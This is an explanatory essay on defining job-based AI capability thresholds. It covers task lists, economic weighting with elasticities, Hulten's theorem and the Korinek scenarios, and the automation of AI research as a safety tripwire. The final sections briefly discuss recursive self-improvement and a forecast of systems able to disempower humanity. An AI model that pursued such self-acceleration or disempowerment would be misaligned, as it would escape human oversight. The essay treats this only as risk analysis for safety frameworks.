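Two occupations could fit a theory by luck, so Autor and Thompson also examined 303 occupations over the same period. They identified the tasks each one had lost and gained by comparing its description in a 1977 government dictionary of occupations with its entry in the 2018 edition of O*NET (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They measured the expertise in a task by how specialised the vocabulary in its description was. When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent. Independently of expertise, occupations that lost tasks tended to lose both pay and jobs.

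The wage results seem to be fairly strong evidence for the framework, but the inventory clerks are a weaker example than they appear in the table. Online shopping greatly increased demand for warehouse workers in those years, which probably explains a good part of the 175 percent. Vocabulary is also an indirect measure of expertise, since an official may describe the same task in plainer words forty years later.

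A task's difficulty also depends on who does it. Proofreading is an expert task for an editorial assistant and an easy one for a professor. Autor and Thompson expect AI coding tools to raise the pay of senior software engineers, because the tools take over the easy parts of their work. They expect entry-level pay to fall, because writing basic code was the most expert task junior engineers did. A single figure for the share of programmers' tasks that have been automated would hide this difference between senior and junior engineers.

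Under this framework, automation changes the pass mark as well as the task list. If getting witness statements is one of the paralegal's more expert tasks, the people who still do the job in ten years will be better at it than today's paralegals. A threshold that requires the system to match "a typical paralegal" then becomes harder to reach each year, even though the task is the same. If the remaining task is only to collect a signature, almost anyone could do the job, and the same threshold would be easier to reach. To keep the standard fixed, the assessor has to specify which year's paralegals are the comparison group, or keep samples of their work.

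### Displacement and new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe two opposite effects of technology on the tasks people do. In displacement, machines take over tasks that people used to do. In reinstatement, innovation creates new tasks in which people have a comparative advantage, meaning that their performance relative to machines is better on these tasks than on others. Visiting elderly clients would be such a task for the paralegals.

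*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) estimated the size of both effects in the United States between 1980 and 2016. It divided workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born in the country. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell 12 percent relative to other groups and its hours of work per person fell 8.2 percent. When a group gained 10 percent in new tasks, its relative wages rose 8.5 percent and its hours rose 26 percent. Adding these figures gives only a rough guide, but it suggests that a group that both lost and gained a tenth of its tasks would work about 18 percent more hours at slightly lower relative wages.

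The two effects together account for 67 to 84 percent of the differences in wage growth between groups. This comparison cannot show whether automation made workers as a whole richer or poorer, because a technology that raised everyone's productivity and pay by the same amount would not change the differences between groups.

New tasks can add up to new occupations. Autor and Thompson note that US statistical agencies did not recognise web designers before 1990 or data scientists before 2018, and that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Such work also tends to pay well at first, because few people yet have the expertise it needs, according to research by Autor and others described in MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*

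New tasks may not appear as fast as AI automates existing ones. Autor and Thompson warn that new expertise may emerge too slowly, and that it usually benefits people other than those who lost their work. The historical estimates also come from a period when a machine that took over one task could rarely learn the next one by itself.

Comparative advantage also complicates assessment. A firm may give a new task to people because its AI system is more useful elsewhere, even though the system could do the task acceptably. The assessor therefore has to test the system on the tasks that people still do, rather than assume it cannot do them.

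### Bank tellers and cash machines

Cash machines took over one of a bank teller's main tasks, handing out money, but for decades the number of tellers did not fall. In a 2015 article on the history of automation, David Autor, drawing on work by the economist James Bessen, reported that US banks had about 100,000 cash machines in 1995 and 400,000 in 2010. The number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, though tellers fell as a share of all jobs.

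The number of tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, as branches needed fewer people to handle cash. This was nearly offset by a rise of more than 40 percent in the number of urban branches, partly because branches had become cheaper to run and partly because deregulation let banks open more. Tellers also came to spend less time counting money and more time getting to know customers and selling them loans, credit cards and other products.

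The number of bank tellers fell after 2010, and by the early 2020s the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted fewer than 400,000. The usual explanation is that customers began to bank online and on their phones, so banks closed branches. People who cite tellers as proof that automation does not destroy jobs often leave out this decline.

Cash machines did a similar part of the teller's 1980 job throughout, while teller employment first rose and then fell. Anyone who judged the machines by the number of tellers would have underrated them in 2010 and overrated them ten years later. Employment could fall without a machine that did everything a teller did, because customers stopped needing some of those things at a counter. Similarly, if courts began to accept statements that witnesses recorded and signed on their phones, the paralegal's twentieth task might disappear without any improvement in the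 AI system.

### Would a laboratory milestone end human work?

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that no milestone an AI company might reach in its laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He divides the path from an invention to its economic effects into four stages:

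1. Researchers improve what AI models can do.
2. Companies build products, such as coding agents, that make those abilities useful.
3. Early users learn how to work with the products.
4. Organisations change their structure, training and rules to take full advantage of them.

Narayanan expects the fourth stage to take decades, and says it has not really started even in software engineering, where workers took up AI early. His main precedent is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners at first replaced the engine with an electric one, left everything else in place, and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, when they rearranged the factory around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers. He compares the early attempt to the hope that AI will be a drop-in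 replacement, a system that takes over a person's whole job without anyone reorganising the work around it.

In a note published in September 2026, Narayanan went further and predicted that even automating 100 percent of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would not cause a sudden change. He thinks that AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, and that people will keep the "interstitial tasks", which are essential but hard to define. For the paralegal, these might include noticing that two witnesses contradict each other and deciding whom to tell.

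That prediction is less surprising than it sounds, because "100 percent" covers only the tasks that somebody can specify. People would still do much of the work of fitting those tasks together.

Narayanan's best current evidence comes from software, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. He observes that these teams still need engineers and that the benefit to users is unclear. Anthropic's engineers are an example of how much a job can change while people remain in it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. This self-reported figure counts code rather than finished products.

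#### The reply: AI may learn faster than jobs change

Electric motors could not learn a new task or help redesign the factory, but AI systems can learn from examples without anybody first writing down the rules. Autor and Thompson regard this as the main difference between AI and earlier technology. If they are right, AI may soon take over the work that people move into. Suppose a firm needs three years to work out a new set of tasks and train its staff. If AI learns those tasks ten years after the firm starts, the staff have seven years of useful work after the training. If AI learns them in one year, the new job disappears before the training ends.

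This has happened in at least one field, chess. For a short time, teams of a person and a computer played better than either could alone, and then computers improved so much that the person no longer helped. Autor and Thompson think customer service may be on the same path. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do* adds that experts have repeatedly drawn lines between what machines can and cannot do, such as between routine and non-routine tasks, and that technology has crossed them. "Interstitial" could be the next such line. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes it far easier to practise than most jobs.

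The reply is stronger against the idea that people will always have new tasks than against Narayanan's claim about suddenness. A firm that is slow to reorganise is also slow to dismiss people, so employment might decline gradually even if AI learned every new task quickly. The exception is a drop-in replacement. If a system could do all of a paralegal's work, including handling the inbox, dealing with colleagues and doing the interstitial tasks, the firm would not have to reorganise anything and could replace the paralegal about as fast as it can hire a new one. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on whether such a system is possible, which we can't determine from the factory analogy.

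Not everyone who expects very fast progress believes that current systems are close to this. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but says that today's models lack basic abilities to learn and that this limits their productivity. He considers it naive to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work. If he is right, the reply describes future systems better than present ones.

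Narayanan's claim is about adoption, so it could be true even if a system had already reached a capability threshold. It matters to an assessor mainly because it implies that a test of tasks that can be specified will give a misleading picture of the whole job.

#### Evidence that could decide between them

The most direct evidence would be how long new tasks can be done acceptably only by people. Researchers could collect tasks that first appear in job advertisements in a given year and test AI systems on them every six months. If systems typically took a decade to do the tasks acceptably, people would have time to move into new work. If that time fell to a year or two and kept shrinking, they might not, and the reply would look right.

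A second measure is how many hours people spend on work between the listed tasks. If Narayanan is right, these hours will stay roughly constant, or grow, as AI comes close to doing every task on the list. If they fell towards zero in firms that had changed nothing else, that would be strong evidence against his argument. Gans, for other reasons, suggests collecting similar data, including how workers use their time before and after AI adoption, the quality of the remaining tasks, and vacancies for new specialist roles.

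It would also help to know how long a new system takes to become useful in an ordinary office. A drop-in replacement should need about as much preparation as a new employee. A system that works only after a year of changes to files, software and procedures is more like the electric motor.

The evidence from software supports Narayanan's view so far, since AI has increased the amount of code much more than the number of releases. But coding agents are recent, and engineers may be in a short period like the one in chess when human help still improved a computer's play.

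### Frozen and updated task lists

An assessor can freeze the task list at a stated date or update it as the job changes. A system can appear to have improved under one method but not the other.

Suppose the system can do 10 of the paralegal's 20 tasks. The firm assigns those 10 to the system and gives the paralegal six new tasks that the system can't do. A year later, a better version can do three more of the original tasks and one of the new ones.

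| Task list | First version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen: the original 20 tasks | 10 of 20 (50%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Updated: the 16 tasks the paralegal now does | 10 of 20 (50%) before the job changed | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Whole service: all 26 tasks, whoever does them | 10 of 26 (38%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |

The score on the updated list halves even though the system has improved. This will tend to happen whenever firms move people away from tasks that AI can do. A system might never reach a threshold that requires 95 percent of an updated list, and the failure would result more from how firms assign work than from the system's limitations.

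The frozen list avoids this. An assessor can use it to compare systems from different years, and nobody can change the verdict by redefining the job. These are good reasons to use one in a contract or a safety commitment. But it goes out of date. A list frozen in 1940 would leave out the specialties in which most Americans worked by 2018, so passing it would show only that a machine could do the work of 1940.

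The tasks within an occupation change over time, so updating the list of occupations would not be enough either. In *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure*, Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2017) used the text of job advertisements to study the decline of routine tasks between 1960 and 2000. They found that changes within occupations accounted for at least as much of the decline as workers moving between occupations. An assessor who kept the 1960 task list for each occupation and updated only the number of people in it would have missed at least half of the decline.

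Tests with a fixed set of tasks can also become uninformative within months. Epoch AI notes that AI models reached the level of human experts on GDPval soon after its release, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. The self-contained tasks in such a test are the ones a firm can most easily hand over to AI. As the firm does so, more of the remaining job is work that the test never covered.

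Updated lists better show what people are still paid to do, which a government planning retraining would want to know. But if firms split the old job between specialists or merge it with another, the assessor has to decide which of the new jobs is its successor. Gans warns that studies with fixed job boundaries can misjudge the effect on workers in either direction, depending on whether firms create narrower or broader roles.

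The whole-service list is probably the best of the three for tracking progress, because a task stays on the list when a machine takes it over from a person. To make the list, the assessor must study everything the firm does to serve a client, including what its machines do, and databases of human occupations such as O*NET do not cover that.

When a threshold has consequences, one workable approach is to use a frozen task list to decide whether a system has reached it, and to publish the system's score on the whole service beside that verdict. The threshold's wording would specify the edition of the list, the date and the comparison group, for example "the tasks of US paralegals in the 2026 edition of O*NET, to the standard of people who held the job that year". If the system scored 95 percent on the frozen list and 54 percent on the whole service, readers would know that it had learned most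 of the old job and that the work had since changed.

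## Present or future economic value as the weight

Whether machines "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as the OpenAI Charter puts it, depends on which period's work and earnings are used. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, and now very few do. Machines took over much of the work, though imports and better farming methods also reduced it. Tractors and combine harvesters probably meet the Charter's standard for the work of 1700, valued at what it earned then, but they clearly don't for today's work, because farming is now a small part of the economy.

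Any frozen task list has the same problem, because the list does not determine how much each task counts. Tasks can be weighted by what they earn at a fixed date before automation (present value) or by what they earn after prices, wages and jobs have adjusted to AI (future value). For the paralegal's 19 tasks, the two sets of weights could differ greatly.

Togelius (2024) argues in *On the "economic definition" of AGI* that work becomes less valuable once machines outperform people at it, and that people then find other valuable work. He points out that someone living 1,000 years ago would not have expected jobs such as rheumatologist or financial controller. If he is right, and the Charter's definition refers to whatever work is valuable on the day of the test, then it has the same problem as an updated task list, and a system might never meet it.

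### An exchange about farm machines

The farming example comes from an exchange between two pseudonymous users of LessWrong, an online forum. In *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, ParrotRobot (2025), an engineer who builds AI systems, complains that OpenAI left the meaning of "most" painfully vague. ParrotRobot thinks the natural reading is that AI could still do more than half of the economically valuable work after the economy has adjusted. AI would then earn more than half of GDP, and labour much less than half.

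The best argument for this reading is that it correctly excludes farm machines. ParrotRobot adds that under present-value weights, AGI could also arrive without anyone noticing. If firms wrote more and more ordinary software for 50 years, until it did half of today's tasks, people would see normal economic growth.

The other commenter, robo, prefers to weight by present economic value. Suppose someone in 1800 could telephone 2025 and ask what share of the economy is mechanised farming and what share is top hats. Both answers would be tiny, so the caller might conclude that the two inventions would matter about equally. But mechanised farming, unlike top hats, freed a large part of the workforce to do something else. A small share of later spending can mean that a technology was unimportant, or that it succeeded so completely that its product became cheap.

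Each side also faces a counterexample. Against using future values, robo describes a world in which AI does all remote work and is "too cheap to meter", while human hands are still valuable. Most spending might then go to plumbers, nurses and cooks, so AI would fail the test despite doing every office job. ParrotRobot accepts this result, arguing that people in that world would see the work they still do and would not say that AGI had arrived. That may be a fair prediction of how people would talk, but it is less helpful to someone writing a threshold today, who would presumably want the end of all human office work to count toward meeting it.

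Farm machines are a counterexample to weighting tasks by their present economic value. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about forecasting AI, Tom Davidson estimates that people may have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture. The methods they used came nowhere near automating the rest. A collection of narrow machines can therefore score high when tasks are weighted by their value before automation.

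The two halves of ParrotRobot's reading also differ more than they seem to. Workers earn about 60 percent of income in the United States, and the owners of buildings, machines and other capital earn the rest. If AI took over half of all paid work at unchanged prices, payments for its work would equal about 30 percent of GDP. For those payments to reach half of GDP, AI would have to take over about five-sixths of the work.

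### How cheap tasks lose their share of spending

Suppose that tasks worth 95 percent of all value become 100 times cheaper, and that the other tasks keep their price. Before the change, people spend $19 on the first group for every $1 they spend on the second. What they spend afterwards depends on how much more of the cheap tasks they buy, and so on how well the tasks substitute for each other (the elasticity, σ). Relative to the other tasks, they buy 100^σ times as much. With w for the present share and p for the new price as a fraction of the old one, the later share is:

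later share = w × p^(1−σ) / (w × p^(1−σ) + 1 − w)

This formula is a two-task version of the one that *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses to track spending on tasks as AI changes their cost. The table gives the automated tasks' share of spending for three sizes of price cut.

| Elasticity | 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | 1,000 times cheaper |
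|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 66% | 38% |
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At an elasticity of zero, people buy tasks in fixed proportions, such as one witness statement for each case. If the price of the automated tasks falls to a hundredth of what it was, spending on them falls from $19 to 19 cents for every $1 spent on the rest. At an elasticity of 1, people respond to the same price drop by buying 100 times as much of the automated tasks, so their share of spending stays the same. At 2, people buy 10,000 times as much, perhaps because they now get a lawyer's draft for every small purchase.

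Togelius's claim that automated work loses its value is therefore true of the price of each piece of work, but not always of total spending on it. ParrotRobot mentions a simple economic model in which earning more than half of income corresponds to doing more than half of the tasks. That is a good approximation only when the elasticity is close to 1.

If tasks are weighted by future value and the elasticity is below 1, a cheaper system can fail a threshold that a more expensive one passes. Suppose the threshold requires AI to have more than half of later spending, and the elasticity is 0.5. A system that does the 95 percent at a hundredth of the old price passes, with 66 percent of spending. A successor that does exactly the same work at a thousandth of the old price fails, with 38 percent. The result switches from pass to fail when the price drops to 1/361 of its old level.

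The elasticity is uncertain. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 for tasks across the whole economy, a value that goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. For a 100-fold price cut, that range implies a share anywhere from 66 percent to above 95 percent, even if everyone agrees on what AI can do.

#### Baumol's cost disease

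The calculation assumes that the prices of the remaining tasks stay the same, but they may rise. The economist William Baumol explained why in the 1960s, with musicians as his best-known example. A string quartet still takes four players the same number of minutes to perform as when it was written. Factory workers produce far more per hour than they once did and earn more as a result. Orchestras have to raise pay too, or musicians will leave for other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, though a country that has it is getting richer and can afford more concerts as well as more factory goods.

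Like the quartet, the witness statement still takes as much human time as before. If AI raises productivity and wages elsewhere, the firm may have to pay twice as much for those two hours. The other 19 tasks would then be 200 times cheaper relative to the twentieth, instead of 100, and at an elasticity of 0.5 their later share would be 57 percent instead of 66.

Wages for the remaining work could also fall. If AI displaces many office workers and they start collecting witness statements, the firm can pay less for each statement. This again depends on how fast people can change jobs and on client demand for the service, neither of which is a property of the AI system.

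### Old baskets, new baskets and Hulten's theorem

Statisticians who measure inflation face a similar choice. They can take the basket of goods that people bought in an earlier year and calculate what it costs now (a base-year index), or take the basket that people buy now and calculate what it would have cost then (a current-year index).

Suppose a client used to spend $100 on legal work, $95 of it on the tasks that later became 100 times cheaper. The same work now costs $5.95 (95 cents plus $5), so legal work is about 17 times cheaper for the old mix of tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, the client now buys 10 times as much of the automated work relative to the rest. This new mix costs $14.50 ($9.50 plus $5) and would once have cost $955, so it is about 66 times cheaper. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the client now buys a different mix of work. The improvement in what the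 client can get for a given amount of money is between the two, at about 48 times.

A threshold that weights tasks by their present economic value is like a price index that uses an old basket of goods. It measures how much of the earlier work AI can do, but misses anything people began to buy because its price fell.

Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten, estimates economy-wide effects from present shares of spending. If markets work efficiently and the cost of a task falls slightly, the productivity of the whole economy rises by that fall multiplied by the task's share of spending. In ParrotRobot's informal version, the economy is "11% bottlenecked" on a sector that makes up 11 percent of GDP.

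The theorem works very well for small changes. If tasks that account for 95 percent of value become 1 percent cheaper, it gives a gain of 0.95 percent. The exact answer is almost the same whatever the elasticity of substitution between tasks, so an economist can make this estimate without knowing that elasticity.

It can be badly wrong for a 100-fold change. The exact total cost of the work, as a fraction of its old cost, is (w × p^(1−σ) + 1 − w)^(1/(1−σ)). The table shows how many times cheaper the work becomes under each method.

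| Elasticity | Old basket | New basket | Hulten's theorem with present shares | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 17 | 79 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 66 | 79 | 48 |
| 1 | 17 | 95 | 79 | 79 |
| 2 | 17 | 100 | 79 | 95 |

The theorem gives 79 in every row because it applies the 95 percent share to the whole price cut. When the elasticity is below 1, the automated tasks' share of spending shrinks as their price falls, so each further step of the cut helps less than the last, while above 1 their share grows and each step helps more.

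The economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi worked out the effects of large changes that the theorem omits. These effects depend on how the shares move, which in turn depends on the elasticities. When tasks are complements, the theorem overstates the benefit of a large improvement and understates the damage from a large loss.

The share of spending that goes to automated tasks can greatly understate how much output would fall if the automation failed. Suppose tasks cannot substitute for one another (an elasticity of substitution of zero), AI has made 95 percent of them 100 times cheaper, and those tasks now take 16 percent of spending. If the AI then broke down and those tasks went back to their old price, an economist who relied on the 16 percent would expect output to fall by about half. It would actually fall by 94 percent. The same is probably true to some extent of farm machinery,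 whose share of today's economy is a poor guide to what would happen if it disappeared.

Economists can avoid much of the error by updating the shares every year and adding up the small changes. Statistical offices do something similar when they link one year's prices to the next. But this only works for past changes, because future shares aren't known yet.

### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu applied Hulten's theorem to AI. He estimated which tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each, then weighted the savings by the tasks' present share of the economy. Korinek and colleagues say their mildest scenario, in which AI makes US GDP 1.6 percent higher in 2030, is only slightly above his modest estimate.

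Calculations by Korinek and colleagues suggest that the number is not small because of the theorem, even though the theorem fails for large changes. In their middle scenario, AI affects 30 percent of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay. Firms use it on 40 percent of the instances of those tasks, and each use saves 0.45 in logarithms (a cost reduction of about 36 percent). Labour accounts for 60 percent of costs. Multiplying these gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, a productivity gain of about 3.2 percent, while the exact solution of their model is 2.9 percent.

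The same shortcut gives about 15 percent for the inputs to their extreme scenario. The full model gives 13.4 percent, including a small gain from faster research. The theorem therefore somewhat overstates AI's effect here, as expected when tasks are complements, and it can produce a large number. An economist who thinks Acemoglu's estimate is too low has to argue mainly that AI will affect more tasks, save more on each, or do something outside the sum, such as create new products.

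The theorem held up because AI cuts costs by at most about half in these scenarios. For work that AI does at a hundredth of the human cost, present shares would be a much worse guide.

### A capability forecast with fixed weights

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) weights cognitive tasks by their present economic value. Davidson uses these weights to forecast the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. His central estimate was three years, with a wide range on either side.

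AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from doing the engineering and changing their workflows to use it, could do so within a year if they made it a priority, and would have enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. The forecast is therefore about capability under stated economic conditions. Davidson separately expected that AI companies and their customers would take around ten years to move from 20 percent to more than 95 percent in practice.

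The report and *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a guide to the report's model, both take the weights from 2020, while Davidson's post gives the year as 2022. The difference would hardly matter to a forecast this uncertain, but a contract would have to specify the year, especially if AI had made tasks such as translation much cheaper between the two years.

Davidson knows that the weights will change. He calculates that automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world GDP, since GDP is about $100 trillion and roughly half of it pays for labour. He notes that Baumol effects will shrink the automated tasks' share of GDP without reducing the gain in total GDP. He chose 20 percent as a starting point because he thought AI might reach 5 percent through one or two isolated successes, such as driving, and might already have transformed the economy by 50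 percent.

Equal steps on this scale have unequal effects on GDP. In a simplified version of the model, automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies GDP by at least 1/(1 − x), because people move to the remaining tasks and AI at least matches their previous output on the automated ones. If AI labour is unlimited and Davidson's guess about how strongly the remaining tasks limit output is right, the multiplier is 1/(1 − x)³.

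| Share of tasks automated | Smallest effect on GDP | Largest effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | about 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | about 60 times |

A system that has gone from doing 20 to 50 percent of tasks, by value, has raised output by much more than another 30 percent. At 100 percent, the weights stop mattering, because the system can do every task, whatever its price. The dispute between ParrotRobot and robo therefore affects Davidson's starting point but not his endpoint, except for tasks that appear after 2020.

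### One scenario, several percentages

Korinek and colleagues, who published their scenarios through the Anthropic Institute in September 2026, weight each task by what it earned in 2024, which they describe as the last year before the use of large language models spread. In their summary of the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of "today's cognitive work" by 2030, meaning the tasks of management, professional, sales and office occupations, which employ 62 percent of US workers. They present the three scenarios as illustrations and assign them no probabilities.

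| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all paid work that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people actually do with AI or leave to it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all paid work done with or by AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | more than double |
| Fraction of it that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
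| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI affects 80 percent of cognitive work and 50 percent of all paid work, and it performs 48 percent of cognitive work and 30 percent of all paid work. All four figures use 2024 weights, but fixing the date of the weights does not settle whether AI has overtaken people at most economically valuable work. An assessor also has to decide whether physical work counts and whether the threshold concerns what AI can do or what firms have given it to do. The share of work AI affects is also a loose measure of ability, because it includes tasks on which AI only assists.

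Future-value weights give even lower figures. The tasks that AI does alone in this scenario made up about 16 percent of all spending in 2024 and, by Korinek and colleagues' formula, make up about 12 percent in 2030. The drop is fairly small because AI cuts their cost only by about half. Capital as a whole earns 55 percent of income by then, but most of that goes to the owners of ordinary buildings and machines, so the figure doesn't show that AI passes ParrotRobot's income test.

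Wages show the Baumol effect. Cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less than they would have without AI, while workers in all other occupations earn 33.6 percent more, because AI has not automated their tasks and demand for those tasks grows as the economy gets richer. If an assessor updated the weights from 2024 to 2030, an electrician's work would count for considerably more and an accountant's for less. AI's score would fall, as it can when the task list is updated.

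These results rely on some strong assumptions. The model gives AI and human versions of the same task an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the same as for two unrelated tasks, so it treats a contract review by AI as a poor substitute for one by a person. That elasticity seems too low for work that clients cannot tell apart. The model also leaves out advances in robotics, which is one reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. If robots began to do electricians' work, the price of that work would rise by less than the model projects, or fall.

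### If AI can eventually do everything

The calculation with the 95 percent of tasks suggests that AI's share of spending will tend towards zero if tasks are complements. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that nearly all income will eventually go to computing. The results differ because in Restrepo's model AI can eventually do every task.

Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of computing. The definition needs no weights, since it covers all work, though doing some of that work by computer may be far too expensive. He then assumes that computing power grows without limit and divides work into two kinds:

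- Bottleneck work is work that has to expand if the economy is to keep growing without limit, because otherwise its price would rise without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science.
- Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows, without its price running away. His possible examples include the arts, hospitality and customer support.

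(This is a narrower meaning of "bottleneck" than elsewhere in this account, where it is any task that limits the output of a job.)

In the model, AI eventually takes over all bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages have a ceiling because nobody will pay a person more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work. Output keeps growing with computing power, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero, but wages stay positive and are on average higher than before AGI.

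In the paralegal example, the future-value weights depend on whether a machine can ever get the witness statement, at any cost. If it cannot, the statement may become so expensive that the other 19 tasks are a trivial part of the bill. If it can, the price of a statement cannot rise above the cost of the machine, and nearly all of the bill may eventually go to computing. Learning this one last task can therefore take AI from almost none of the value to almost all of it. The weight given to the 95 percent of tasks AI can already do thus depends on what happens to the remaining 5 percent.

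The ceiling on labour's share is the computing needed to replicate all human work, divided by the sum of that amount and all the computing there is. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second, that the world's computers now perform about 10^21, and that they might one day perform 10^54. At that upper estimate for the brain, 1,000 people would match all of today's computers, and ten billion people would be a negligible fraction of the long-run figure. These numbers are very speculative, but the ceiling falls as long as computing keeps growing and human abilities do not.

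It is hard to predict what people will pay for. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) expect labour's share of income to collapse if machines become good substitutes for people across production. But they point out that total spending on horses and sailboats has not approached zero, even though motor vehicles and motorboats replaced them for most purposes. People may similarly keep paying for human childcare, sport and religious services. Economic theory, they write, "cannot tell us the future relative prices" of such services, and a threshold weighted by future economic value depends on those prices.

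### Which weights for which purpose

Present-value weights are better for forecasting capability. They have the advantages of a frozen task list, and a system cannot stop meeting the threshold because it became cheaper. The forecast should specify the year and the country, because pay for the same task can differ greatly between India and the United States. It should also specify how to weight unpaid work, such as caring for a parent, which gets no weight under market prices.

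Two additions would deal with the farm machine counterexample. The base year should be recent, so that the list contains only tasks that people still do and excludes work that tractors took over long ago. The threshold should also expire, perhaps ten years after the base year, so that fifty years of ordinary software could not add up to AGI. A possible wording is *AI systems that can, before 2036, do the tasks that earned at least half of all US wages in 2026*. This wording does not define "can", but Davidson's definition of "readily" is a reasonable model.

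For economic effects, the choice between present and future weights depends on the size of the effects and on who wants to know. A finance ministry that expects AI to save a few percent on some tasks can get a good first estimate by multiplying the savings by those tasks' present shares of the economy. If the savings could be 100-fold, it needs a model that includes elasticities, and should try several values for them. Once the changes have happened, it can update the shares each year. A ministry that wants to know whether taxes on wages will still raise enough money needs future values, because it is trying to predict labour's future share of income.

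A safeguard has to take effect by the time the danger appears, which almost entirely rules out future-value weights, because prices and wages adjust only after the system has been in use for years. Present-value weights can also be a bad choice, because a task's pay has little to do with how dangerous it would be for AI to do it. AI research is a tiny part of the wage bill, so a system could learn to do all of it and barely change a score for the whole economy. Davidson assumed that AI research would be somewhat easier to automate than other work. For example, AI might already do 40 percent of research tasks when it can do 20 percent of tasks in general.

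In his post, Davidson also estimates a chance of about 15 percent that AI will add less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy before some system is capable of disempowering humanity. He calls this estimate especially shaky, but if it is even roughly right, a company that waited for a large economic effect before tightening its precautions would be taking a considerable risk. A safeguard for AI research should give weight to the tasks involved in that research, regardless of their economic value.

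## Thresholds for replacing AI researchers

AI research is the job for which AI companies have had to decide whether a system has reached a job-based threshold. The worry is that systems able to do their developers' work would help build better systems, which would speed up the work again, until safety precautions fell behind. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes widely differing views of the growing use of AI in research. Some observers take it as evidence that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of ordinary software tools.

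### The wording of the thresholds

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) calls this kind of threshold a tripwire, meaning a capability so dangerous that a developer commits in advance to take costly precautions, such as strong protection against theft of the model, and to delay the model if the precautions are not ready. One of his six tripwires is the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and development (R&D). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contain similar thresholds. The table gives the 2025 versions, mostly in paraphrase.

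| Source | What the AI system has to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fully automate the work of an "entry-level, remote-only" researcher at Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | Fully automate the work of "any team of researchers" at Google that tries to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost |
| OpenAI, High level | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good "mid-career research engineer" would, compared with 2024 |
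| OpenAI, Critical level | Be a superhuman research scientist, or cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 |
| Karnofsky | Do all the tasks of AI research, "or the equivalent", at similar cost, or dramatically accelerate the research by any mechanism |

Suppose an AI system can do 19 of a research team's 20 tasks. It can write code, run experiments and plot the results, but it cannot tell which strange results are worth following up.

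This system might reach Anthropic's threshold, even though "fully automate" sounds strict. New researchers often leave such decisions to a senior colleague, so making them may not be part of the entry-level job. If Anthropic expects new researchers to make these decisions themselves, the system does not reach the threshold. The wording also sets no limit on supervision, and people in their first research job usually get a lot of it.

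Google DeepMind's threshold is defined by a team's work. The team includes the senior colleague, so the missing task counts and the system does not meet the threshold. A team's work also includes the coordination that a list of one person's tasks tends to leave out. But "any team" could mean every team or at least one, and a system might replace one narrowly focused team years before it could replace the others.

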